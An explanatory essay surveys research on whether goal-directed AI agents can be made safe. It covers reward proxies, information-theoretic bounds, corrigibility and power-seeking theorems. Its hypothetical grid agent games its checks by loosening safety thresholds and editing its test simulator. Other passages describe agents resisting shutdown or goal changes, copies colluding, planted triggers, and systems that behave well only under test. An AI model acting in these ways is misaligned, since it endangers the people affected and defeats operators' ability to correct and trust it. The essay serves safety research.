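# Can goal-directed AI agents acting in the real world be made safe?

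## The question and the terms needed to ask it

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and carries them out with little step-by-step direction from people. It might drive a car or maintain a company's software. A *goal-directed* agent prefers some outcomes to others and chooses its actions by their expected effect on those outcomes. Researchers disagree about whether people can make a very capable agent of this kind safe once it acts in the real world. Some have proved theorems which suggest, under stated assumptions, that people can't. Others have proposed designs that they expect to be safe. The disagreement is partly over facts about AI systems and partly over what "can" and "safe" mean.

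*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the worry with an imaginary case. An electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that runs its grid. The company scores the agent on the number of outages and on whether the software passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages on this grid occur because the software shuts down part of the network as a protection when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and edits the simulator so that the software keeps passing its tests. Both scores are now excellent, but the grid is at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

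The company could close this loophole by locking the thresholds and the simulator. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any one failure after spotting it, but they worry about the number of failures that nobody has thought of yet. They also point out that an incompetent agent would do little damage here, because an agent that acted at random would struggle even to write a change that the company's engineers would accept.

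### Objectives and training

The company wants a reliable grid. Its *true reward* scores every possible outcome exactly according to this wish, and nobody can write it down in full. The *proxy reward* is the imperfect substitute the agent receives, here the outage count and the test results. Designers can write a proxy by hand or derive it from data. In one common method, people choose one output from each of many pairs, engineers fit a neural network to predict those choices, and the network's predictions become the reward.

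The grid agent's objective is also *consequentialist*, which means that it scores outcomes only, however the agent brought them about. A little notation helps. A policy π is a complete rule for what to do in each situation, and ρ(o | π) is the probability that outcome o follows if the agent adopts π. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected proxy reward:

Σ ρ(o | π) r̂(o), summed over all outcomes o.

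The company receives Σ ρ(o | π) r\*(o), where r\* is the true reward. Both sums use the same policy and world but different rewards. If r̂ and r\* disagree mainly about outcomes that take great skill to reach, an unskilled agent is unlikely to reveal the disagreement.

An outcome in this model can be a long record that includes logs and test results, so a consequentialist objective can still penalise a forbidden edit that leaves a trace. The alternative is to score the actions themselves, as engineers do when they train a system to imitate people. But this gives up much of the appeal of a very capable agent, because with a consequentialist objective a designer could reward the agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

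*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. Developers often stop this training and deploy a *frozen model*, whose parameters no longer change. A frozen model has no reward to maximise while it is in use. Its behaviour results from its earlier training and may or may not amount to pursuing a goal. Marklund and colleagues leave open when frozen models are safe, since their theorem about fixed goals assumes an agent that searches for the best-scoring policy.

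Training can also instil a goal that nobody rewarded, even when the proxy is correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which a video game agent earned reward only for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

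Talking about a frozen model's goal requires a test that does not depend on finding a goal written down inside it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system by how much better than chance an observer can predict its behaviour by assuming that it is optimising a given goal. The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a single choice between two options. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always fled the cheese would also score 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. Goal-directedness in this sense is a matter of degree and does not require an inner desire.

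### Where the worry comes from

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) traces warnings about advanced machines as far back as Samuel Butler in 1863. The argument about goals is more recent. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took special care. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, distinguished two claims. The first is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. The second is that most final goals give an agent reason to adopt the same *instrumental goals*, such as staying in operation, because these are useful for many purposes. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) attributed the problem to giving machines fixed objectives, and proposed machines that stay uncertain about what people want and learn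 it from how people behave.

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets its operators correct it or shut it down and does not work against them. The chess robot lacks this property. If engineers restored the old thresholds on the grid, a corrigible agent would not undo the change. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the idea but found no design that met all the requirements it set. Corrigibility is appealing partly because a designer can aim for it without first specifying everything humans value (Nayebi, 2026).

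### Three properties of a dangerous agent

Bengio and colleagues argue that the kinds of loss of control they fear require an AI system with three properties: intelligence, meaning the ability to acquire and use knowledge; *affordances*, meaning the range of actions open to the system; and goal-directedness. Removing any one of these, they claim, would remove most of the risk. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent and have strong wishes but has no affordances. A language model trained only to predict text contains a great deal of knowledge but has no preference about how the world turns out. The grid agent has all three properties, since it can work out that the thresholds cause the outages, has permission to edit the simulator, and has a score to raise.

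The scheme helps sort proposals, because most of them weaken one of these properties. It is harder to apply to a working system, because each property comes in degrees and a user can restore what a designer removed. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that a pure text predictor starts to act like a goal-directed agent once someone wraps it in a program that writes a goal into its input and carries out its output. Affordances are also easy to underestimate. Human hackers can do a lot with internet access alone, so limiting a system to that access may be a weaker restriction than it looks. The scheme also covers only loss of control, so it leaves out other failures, such as a simple program with a wrong setting, which could also black out a power grid.

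### What a large and varied environment adds

A designer can look through everything an agent might do in a small environment, but this soon becomes impossible as the environment grows. An agent with ten options at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible plans, and every extra account, program or machine it can reach adds options. Unlike chess, a company's computer network has no rules that list the possible moves in advance, so a designer can easily leave out a move such as editing the simulator because it never came to mind.

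Real environments also contain situations that were absent from training, like the coin in its new place. The agent's presence causes some of them. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who get used to self-driving cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them, which would make the cars' earlier safety record a less reliable guide to how safe they are now. They advise developers to assume that conditions will shift, since wide use of powerful AI is likely to create new ones.

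Some other agents, human or artificial, will try to break the system's safeguards. Others may cooperate with it in ways nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues argue that two AI systems would have reason to collude whenever collusion that harmed people would make each system's goal easier to reach, even if nobody had programmed them to collude. Copies of one model are the most likely to do this because they may share the same goals. The *population of agents* means all the agents running in the world, or in one system, including copies of the same model.

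### Four questions inside "can people make it safe?"

Two researchers can answer this question differently without contradicting each other, because it has at least four meanings.

The question may be whether a safe agent exists in principle. The literal answer is trivially yes, because an agent that does nothing leaves the grid as it was. The question is only interesting for useful agents, and even then the answer is often yes. If a team of engineers can run the grid well, some program exists that would issue the same commands in the same circumstances. No such team exists for tasks beyond human skill, so we need another argument that a safe agent exists for them.

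The question may be whether anyone could find a safe agent among all the programs that look similar. Bostrom notes in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goal can be logically possible without being easy to build in practice. The theorem of Marklund and colleagues is relevant here because it concerns how much information a designer would have to supply about the true reward.

Or the question may be whether anyone could verify that the agent is safe. A company might own a safe agent and be unable to tell it from a dangerous one. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an extreme case in which someone plants a trigger in a model and uses cryptography to make it very hard to detect. If someone proved that no test can certify every agent, safe agents could still exist, but owners might have to rely on luck or on agents simple enough to check.

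In its last, practical meaning, the question is whether anyone would build a safe agent that was also useful and affordable. This version matters most to the public, and a theorem alone cannot answer it. A verified design that costs ten times as much, or does half the work, may go unused. Bengio and colleagues describe the commercial and military competition that pushes developers towards more autonomous systems, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a technical solution is not enough unless people adopt it everywhere.

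### Guaranteed and measured safety

The answer to the verification question also depends on what counts as evidence. *Measured safety* is estimated from how often a system fails in tests or in use, while *guaranteed safety* is proved from stated assumptions.

Dalrymple and colleagues infer that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing its test driver probably fails less than once per million miles in the same conditions. That is slightly generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. Establishing the lower rate with 95% confidence takes about three million failure-free miles. The aviation standard that Bengio and colleagues cite is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same arithmetic, testing that directly would take about three billion hours without a catastrophic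 failure, or more than 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft.

Safety engineers can reach such figures partly by calculation. If each of two components fails on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one flight in ten billion. The calculation depends on that independence, and two copies of one AI model may well share the same faults. A second weakness of tests is that they cover only what the testers tried. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of release. A system that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test.

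Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want guarantees with three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification within the model. They compare this with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes weaker guarantees, which give only a probability that a system will meet its specification.

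The proof's weak point is its assumptions. If the model of the grid treats the simulator as out of the agent's reach, the proof does not cover an agent that edits the simulator. A specification can also leave gaps, just as a reward can, and Bengio and colleagues raise this as an objection to the whole approach. For agents that keep learning in changing surroundings, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) offers only a vision of models that a verifier could check.

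### A safer way to pursue the goal, or fewer unsafe agents

Few companies will give up a goal as ordinary as preventing outages, which raises a different question, whether it is enough to make an agent pursue a given goal more safely. This question also has two meanings.

One concerns a single agent. The company could keep the goal and reduce the *optimisation pressure*, which is how hard the agent searches for actions that score well. It could also keep the agent close to a *base policy*, a way of acting that people already find tolerable, such as how the company's own engineers work. Developers of language models already do something similar when they keep a model near its earlier, pretrained version during reinforcement learning. How much of the benefit would remain under these limits is uncertain.

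The other meaning concerns the whole population of agents. One company's agent may be safe while its neighbour's is not, and blackouts can spread between their grids if they are connected. The benefit of making only some agents safe depends on the kind of harm. When each unsafe agent adds a little harm, as with billing errors, replacing any one of them helps a little. But if a single agent can cause the whole disaster, making nine out of ten safe may not prevent it. Bengio and colleagues imagine a hostile AI releasing an engineered virus. Friendly AI systems might design a vaccine quickly, but trials and manufacture would still take months. That delay between attack and defence is unusually long. On a power grid, a safe agent at a neighbouring company might cut the connection in time to stop a blackout from spreading.

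## A proof that fixed goals pursued very capably end badly

The electricity company could repair each loophole in its agent's score once somebody noticed it. Marklund and colleagues asked how much a designer would have to tell the agent beforehand to make such repairs unnecessary. They prove that, under certain conditions, a designer who fixes the agent's goal in advance must supply a minimum number of bits of information about what people want. If the goal contains fewer bits, an agent that pursues it perfectly will on average score below a chosen safety threshold. How alarming this is depends on how large that minimum is, and the paper offers only rough guesses about it.

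### The setting and the definition of catastrophe

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The true reward r\* gives every outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer produces a proxy reward r̂. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and adopts the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. For the grid agent, an outcome is the complete record of its operation, including every engineer's request and every piece of incoming data.

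At the start, nobody has written down the true reward or exactly how the environment works, so the model treats both as random. The *mutual information* between the proxy and the true reward, I(r\*; r̂), is then the number of bits by which knowing the proxy reduces uncertainty about the true reward. If the designer conveys everything in a message of fixed length, the message must be at least that many bits long. A choice between two outputs conveys at most one bit.

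A catastrophic result falls between two reference points. The higher one is the *contemporary value*, the best average result from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the true reward. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and stay on the floor, which is useless but harmless. On the grid, the contemporary value is what the company gets from its own engineers without an agent.

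The lower one is the *primordial value*, V̄, the average result when a perfectly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. If the same robot had superhuman ability and a random neural network as its reward, it would rearrange the world into whatever pattern the network scored highly. Marklund and colleagues expect that to be far worse than a robot lying on the floor. They call performance catastrophic if the average result falls below a threshold V†, which can be anywhere from slightly above the primordial value to the contemporary value.

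The word "catastrophic" therefore fits only some thresholds. If V† were just below the contemporary value, a slightly worse-run grid would count as a catastrophe. The definition also averages over everything the designer is unsure about, so an agent could do well in a large minority of cases and still fall below the threshold.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later dropped the lower reference point. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls it "problematic" because it depends on what an agent with an unrelated goal would really achieve, which isn't obvious. The paper replaces it with the *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events that is unrelated to people's preferences and has the simplest possible description. In its example from the computer game Minecraft, a player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks. A very short program can describe a world of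 random blocks or a world of only air, and the city is gone in both. Both are still much better for the player than a world full of structures the player detests, which a malicious agent might build. Under the new definition, performance is catastrophic to degree η if it loses at least a fraction η of the gap between the value with no agent and the orthogonal value.

This change makes little difference to the theorem. Under its assumptions, all ways of choosing an outcome without knowing people's preferences give the same expected score, so the old and new lower reference points are equal.

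### The theorem and a simple case

Theorem 1 states that if the agent's average result reaches the threshold V†, then

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/α) × KL(V† ‖ q).

Here α is the *attainability*. To find it, take one outcome and ask how likely an agent that knew the environment would be to bring it about if it tried. Average this over all the environments the designer considers possible, then use the figure for the most attainable outcome. The symbol q stands for the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that produces it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

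KL(p ‖ q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when p and q are equal and, for a fixed p, grows without limit as q approaches zero.

The theorem has three conditions besides perfect maximisation. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from one distribution. The range of outcomes the agent could bring about must be unrelated to the true reward. And the proxy must contain no information about the environment beyond what the true reward provides.

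The paper uses a simple case to show where the factor 1/α comes from, and the numbers here are added for illustration. Each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable. Safe outcomes score 1, and the rest score 0. Every policy leads to exactly one attainable outcome, and the policies are arranged so that a policy picked blindly is much more likely to be safe than an outcome picked blindly, which creates the gap between contemporary and primordial value.

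Now suppose that someone gives every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000 and then draws one winning label. Only outcomes with that label are attainable, so each outcome still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being attainable. The agent learns the winning label and brings about whichever outcome with that label has the highest proxy reward. But the designer had to build the proxy before the draw. To make a safe result likely, the designer must make a safe outcome score highest under most of the labels, which amounts to doing the same job a thousand times.

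For the top outcome under a label to be safe half the time, when a blind choice would be safe 1% of the time, the proxy needs at least KL(0.5 ‖ 0.01), or about 2.33 bits, of information about the outcomes with that label. Because rewards are independent, information about one label's outcomes doesn't help with another's, so the total for 1,000 labels is about 2,330 bits. Concentrating on half the labels wouldn't reduce this, because getting 500 of them right with certainty would take about 3,320 bits. Marklund and colleagues compare the proxy to a contingency plan, which has to list further safe outcomes in case the first ones are unattainable.

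### How many bits?

With a threshold of 0.5, q at 0.01 and attainability of one in a billion, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or 290 megabytes. A developer who relied only on pairwise choices would need at least 2.3 billion of them, but the bound is feasible to meet because people have already written far more than 290 megabytes about what they want. The designer can't use much less, though. At the same attainability, a proxy with one megabyte of information about the true reward could not average more than about 0.022.

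Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure from different inputs. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might have to list millions or billions of outcomes. When safe outcomes are very rare, the KL term is roughly the threshold V† times the number of bits needed to identify one of them. If identifying one takes a terabyte and V† is again 0.5, the KL term is about half a terabyte. An attainability of one in a million then gives a bound of about 500,000 terabytes, which no designer could supply.

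| KL term | Attainability | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 bits | one in a million | 290 kilobytes |
| 2.33 bits | one in a billion | 290 megabytes |
| 0.5 terabytes | one in a million | 500,000 terabytes |
| 0.5 terabytes | one in a billion | 500 million terabytes |

Most of the difference between the feasible and the impossible figures comes from the terabyte, which is a weakly supported input. The number of bits needed to identify a safe outcome grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, identifying one takes 6.6 bits, and if one in a trillion is safe, it takes 40. For it to take a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be as rare as a run of eight trillion heads from a fair coin. The full record of a year on the grid might well fill a terabyte, but most of it has no bearing on safety, so a designer who only needs some safe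 outcome can leave that part unspecified.

Safe outcomes may still be extremely rare, because most arrangements of anything are useless. The Minecraft world in the later paper has a billion cells and 440 kinds of block. Specifying the contents of one cell takes about 8.8 bits, so specifying a city that depends on a million particular blocks takes about 1.1 megabytes. Accepting any of a thousand different cities would reduce that by only ten bits. A megabyte is far less than a terabyte, but needing one for each of a billion contingencies would already be a serious burden.

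The attainability figures are guesses too, and making every outcome a thousand times less attainable makes the bound a thousand times larger. If each outcome is a complete record, one in a billion is probably far too high, because no agent could make every customer's demand and every sensor reading over a year match a list written in advance. But a figure low enough for complete records would make the bound enormous even for a thermostat, so a sensible figure has to treat records as equivalent when people don't care about the differences between them.

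### Preferences have structure

The assumption of independent rewards prevents this. If rewards were independent, learning that one blackout is bad would reveal nothing about an identical blackout a second later, and a reward function would amount to a table with an unrelated entry for every outcome. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is a limitation.

Real preferences are more compact, at least in part, since the rule "no blackouts" determines the score of a vast number of outcomes at once. If the whole true reward could be described in ten gigabytes, a message of that size could reproduce it exactly, and no valid bound could exceed ten gigabytes. A bound of 500,000 terabytes therefore assumes that nobody could write down what people want in less space. In the later paper, Marklund and colleagues assume that a person could in principle specify their own preferences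 given enough time, but they don't estimate how long the specification would be.

*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) makes the role of structure precise in a different setting, where a system has to pick good responses to prompts. The paper defines an "alignment dimension", which is roughly the largest number of pairs of responses for which every pattern of preferences remains possible. If the dimension is infinite, no method can learn to choose well. This is the case for independent rewards over infinitely many outcomes, because they leave every pattern possible. That doesn't settle whether it is also the case for human preferences.

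Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues relaxes the assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and rewards are independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but α is now the attainability of a group, and the agent succeeds if it reaches any outcome in that group. Large groups are usually easier to reach, so the bound can only shrink.

Marklund and colleagues argue that the factor won't shrink much. They consider an environment without chance, in which similar outcomes are either all attainable or all unattainable. Reaching a group of similar outcomes is then no easier than reaching any one of them, so if the factor was in the millions before, it stays in the millions.

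That step determines how much relief the theorem gives. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. At least one of them is attainable 63% of the time. With a KL term of 2.33 bits, the bound drops from 2.3 million bits to about 3.7. Real groups presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. On the grid, "the network runs about as well as it does now" covers a huge number of records, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them by leaving the software alone. It is much less clear that an agent could reliably reach any one group of good outcomes in a task such as redesigning the whole network. Even where the bound is tiny, the designer's task may still be hard, because a lower bound only rules out proxies that contain too little information.

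### A world that people have already arranged

The second condition is that all the results a perfect agent could achieve are, taken together, no better than a random sample of all conceivable results. Ordinary behaviour can still be mostly harmless under this condition, as blind policies are in the simple case.

One reason to doubt this is that people deliberately put some bad outcomes out of reach, for example with a mechanical breaker that no software can override. The later paper makes the related point that the state of the world without an agent already reflects human preferences, because people have improved the world and continue to do so, and because they evolved to suit it, as with the oxygen in the air. If such arrangements raised the share of safe outcomes among the attainable ones from 1% to 40%, a bound calculated with q at 0.4 would fall from 290 megabytes to less than 4.

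The error could also be in the opposite direction. It is easier to wreck a power grid than to run one, so good outcomes may be harder to attain than average ones. A very capable agent could also get around many of the safeguards that protect people from less capable agents. The condition is better understood as a neutral starting point than as a description of the world, and the paper doesn't test it in any real environment.

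### Perfect agents and frozen models

The theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment exactly and finds the best policy for its proxy, and no real agent does either. It doesn't give a level of ability at which outcomes turn bad, and Marklund and colleagues separately prove that an agent with a suitably weakened search can do better than no agent.

According to the paper's abstract, the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. But the conclusion includes the caveat that a frozen model does not explicitly optimise such an objective while in use. The two statements are compatible because the first is about objectives and the second is about systems. A reward model fitted to people's choices may well be dangerous to maximise perfectly, but developers use it to adjust a language model for a limited time, usually while keeping the model close to its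 earlier version. The paper lists both practices as ways to limit capability.

The theorem therefore applies most directly to a system that searches for plans as it runs and scores them with a fixed reward. To extend it to a frozen model, someone would have to show that training had produced a system that acts as if maximising such a score, and does so well enough for the theorem to apply.

The third condition also fits current practice poorly. Developers commonly build reward models from language models trained on large amounts of text about how the world works, so the proxy does contain information about the environment. Defenders of the theorem could reply that "the environment" means whatever remains uncertain after this training. That is reasonable, but the attainability figure should then reflect the same knowledge, which on average makes the most attainable outcome more attainable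 and the bound smaller.

### Similar conclusions from other assumptions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), an important forerunner of this theorem, supports the same worry without using a random table of rewards. In its model, resources are limited and people care about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Its example is a website that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and quality of engagement in the proxy. Total value rises at first, then falls because the system keeps taking resources away from diversity and well-being for ever smaller gains in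 revenue and quality of engagement.

They prove that optimising any fixed proxy of this kind eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off, provided that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough and that pushing any attribute to an extreme makes the world either impossible or undesirable. The proof covers every way of optimising the proxy to its limit, but only for proxies that omit an attribute completely. According to *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), Neth (2026) criticised the model for this restriction, because a proxy could instead include every attribute in simplified form.

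In one model by Cross and colleagues, training guarantees that an agent's proxy for human values differs from those values in at most a given share of states. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. People give 0.9 to the state in which both trains go straight, lower scores to the states in which one train turns, and zero to the state in which both turn and crash. A proxy can agree with people about the first three states and give the crash the top score of 1. With twenty switches there are about a million settings, so such a proxy could still satisfy a guarantee of agreement on all but one in a million.

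The result is milder if people regard many states as perfect. A catastrophic proxy then has to be wrong about every perfect state as well as at least one terrible one, because any perfect state that it scored correctly would tie for first place. If half of all states were perfect, it would have to be wrong about more than half of all states. In the calculation in bits, the danger also shrinks as good outcomes become more common. Cross and colleagues show that a terrible proxy can pass the test, but not that training would be likely to produce it. Marklund and colleagues show that every proxy with too little information does badly on average, but they need much stronger assumptions about rewards.

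*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a small error in the reward can also lead to a bad outcome, even in a simple world. Its proxy reward gives M for reaching the real goal and M/20 for being in an intermediate state that helps the agent get there. After reaching the real goal, the agent must wait a long time before it can earn anything again. If the wait lasts a thousand time steps, pursuing the real goal yields only about M/1,000 per time step, while staying in the intermediate state yields M/20. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore stays in the intermediate state and never reaches the real goal.

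### Learning preferences during use

All of these results depend on someone setting the goal once and never changing it. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating it while the agent works. The designer could comment on what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and infer from its surroundings what people want. They prove no theorem about updating the goal, but their simple case shows why it might help.

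The designer had to supply so much information there because the proxy had to cover a thousand labels when only one would win. If the agent learned the winning label first and then asked the designer, the designer would only have to find a safe outcome with that label, and the factor 1/α would disappear. When 1% of outcomes are safe, checking candidates one by one takes about 100 questions on average, however many labels there are. If safe outcomes were so rare that identifying one took a terabyte of information, checking candidates would be hopeless, but describing one safe outcome would still take a millionth of the information needed to describe a million of them.

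This works only if the agent asks before it acts and leaves the designer free to answer, and if the designer can judge a proposed outcome correctly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find comparable conditions in their model, where the human can replace the proxy at regular intervals with one that mentions whatever currently matters most. They prove that this yields steady improvement for a while if the robot meets three conditions. It must waste nothing, which means it gives up an unmentioned attribute only for as much gain as possible elsewhere. It must change the world slowly compared with how quickly the human reacts. It must also not hinder the human's corrections, which is a form of corrigibility. If the robot might waste resources, the most the human can guarantee is zero improvement, by switching it off immediately.

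Irreversible mistakes make it harder for an agent to learn while it acts. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. In each round it has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its overall chance is the product of these. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand rounds. They prove that, in general, an agent that doesn't ask constantly is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

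More hopefully, they also prove that if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, then some method can bring both its shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help toward zero as runs get longer. Here too, the guarantee depends on assuming some structure. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same standard, which is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor. Meeting that standard would be useful on the grid, where experienced engineers exist. It would help much less with tasks that no human knows how to do safely, which are the tasks where consequentialist objectives are most attractive.

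The mentor's answers may also be wrong. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) considers a set of hard cases in which human feedback is misleading, and two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only in those cases. With a limited number of questions, a learner can't reliably tell which world it is in, so it will sometimes pursue the wrong reward. The problem goes away if the learner can recognise the hard cases and ask about them. This is hard in practice, because people often don't know where their own judgement fails.

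*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes a more modest approach and corrects a faulty proxy piece by piece, arguing that a limited number of corrections may be enough for nearly optimal behaviour. It trains an agent on a proxy written by a person, collects human preferences between the agent's behaviour and that of a reference policy, and changes the proxy only where it scored something too highly. The electricity company could use this method to catch loosened thresholds in a simulation, as long as the agent could not edit the simulator. It could not rely on the method for a failure that first appears on the live grid, because a blackout might happen before anyone corrected the proxy.

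## The argument that most goals give an agent reason to seek power

A designer can correct an agent's goal during use only if the agent allows it. According to a long-standing argument, most goals give a capable agent reason to prevent such corrections and to gather resources and influence. If the argument is right, the electricity company could expect the same kind of conflict with its agent no matter what mistake the proxy contained.

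### From useful means to a loss of human control

Agents with very different goals can benefit from the same means. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* compares agents with the goals of getting paperclips, turning a webcam's pixels blue and making people look happy. All of them could achieve more by resisting shutdown, gaining computing power and stopping anyone from changing their goals. The grid agent is in the same position, because it can't prevent next month's outages if the company switches it off today.

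Bostrom calls an instrumental goal *convergent* if attaining it would increase an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals. An agent could have reason to preserve itself even if it didn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom is wary of calling such goals drives, since people file tax returns to avoid trouble without feeling any drive to do so.

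For a software agent, protecting its goal may matter more than surviving, because a copy with the same goal could carry on the work. Bostrom allows that in some cases an agent might change its own goal to win other agents' trust. For example, it might make itself value keeping its promises and let the other agents verify the change.

The argument also assumes that capable agents notice these opportunities. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to notice them. A weak grid agent might never work out that the company's plan to replace it affects its score.

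The conclusion that people will lose power to such agents requires further premises. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues for it from six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build powerful goal-directed agents; (2) there are strong incentives to do so; (3) building agents with acceptable goals is much harder than building ones that merely look good enough to deploy; (4) some of the agents with unacceptable goals seek power over people in high-impact ways; (5) this grows until humanity as a whole has lost power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Because the conclusion depends on all six premises, moderate doubts about each add up. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a 26% chance.

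AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024) discusses a similar argument, which it describes as "suggestive but not watertight". One of its counterarguments is that useful agents may not pursue their goals zealously. Horses, for example, act on their preferences, and they are probably more valuable to people than horses that single-mindedly maximised something would be.

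### A theorem that counts goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. It uses a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state.

Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one final state forever, or stay on, which lets it reach any one of nine other states and remain there. It maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so only the state in which it ends up matters. If the reward of each of the ten states is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Staying on is therefore best for nine in ten goals drawn this way.

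The theorem holds even if the rewards aren't drawn independently. Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards. If shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of any other end state gives a goal for which staying on is best. They prove that at least as many of the shuffled goals favour staying on as favour shutdown. If the ten rewards in the example are all different, staying on is best in exactly nine-tenths of the shuffles.

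They also define power as the ability to achieve many different goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V\* is the highest total reward the agent can obtain starting from state s, and E averages over possible goals. The discount rate γ sets how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of the starting state, because the agent cannot change where it starts. The factor in front keeps the result finite when the agent cares about a very long future. The definition does not refer to power over people. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, power is 0.5 after shutdown and 0.9 when the agent can choose among nine end states.

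Turner and colleagues apply the result to the computer game Pac-Man. In one position, moving left leads to a ghost and a "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of futures open. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's actual score.

The theorem requires that there are finitely many states, that the agent always knows which one it is in, and that it follows the best possible policy for its reward. Shutdown must be a state the agent cannot leave, and the options that avoid shutdown must include at least a matching copy of what shutdown offers. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares about its long-run average reward. An agent that cares only about the next step has no tendency to avoid shutdown. If shutting down and staying on each lead first to a single new state, each choice is best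 for that agent under half of the goals.

Even under these conditions, optimal agents don't always move towards power. In one small environment, one path leads to a place where the agent can still reach all three end states, and another leads to a place where it can reach only two. Power is 3/4 at the first place and 2/3 at the second. But the path to the second is best for two-thirds of goals, because the path to the first is a detour for an agent that doesn't want the extra end state.

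Turner and colleagues say their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, because agents can't observe everything in real tasks and trained agents are rarely optimal. They still expect the main conclusions to generalise. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later dropped the assumption that agents choose optimally and studied a range of decision-makers, including some that learn from experience and some that act at random.

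Avoiding shutdown is different from taking resources people need. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) examines an earlier model, by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, that deals with resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions made of bits. An agent gains a unit of energy by irreversibly scrambling a bit, and can spend a unit to switch another bit to the state it prefers. If the agent is indifferent to a region, it scrambles the bits there whenever it can use the energy elsewhere. It will also do this to a region it cares about if the gain elsewhere is large enough.

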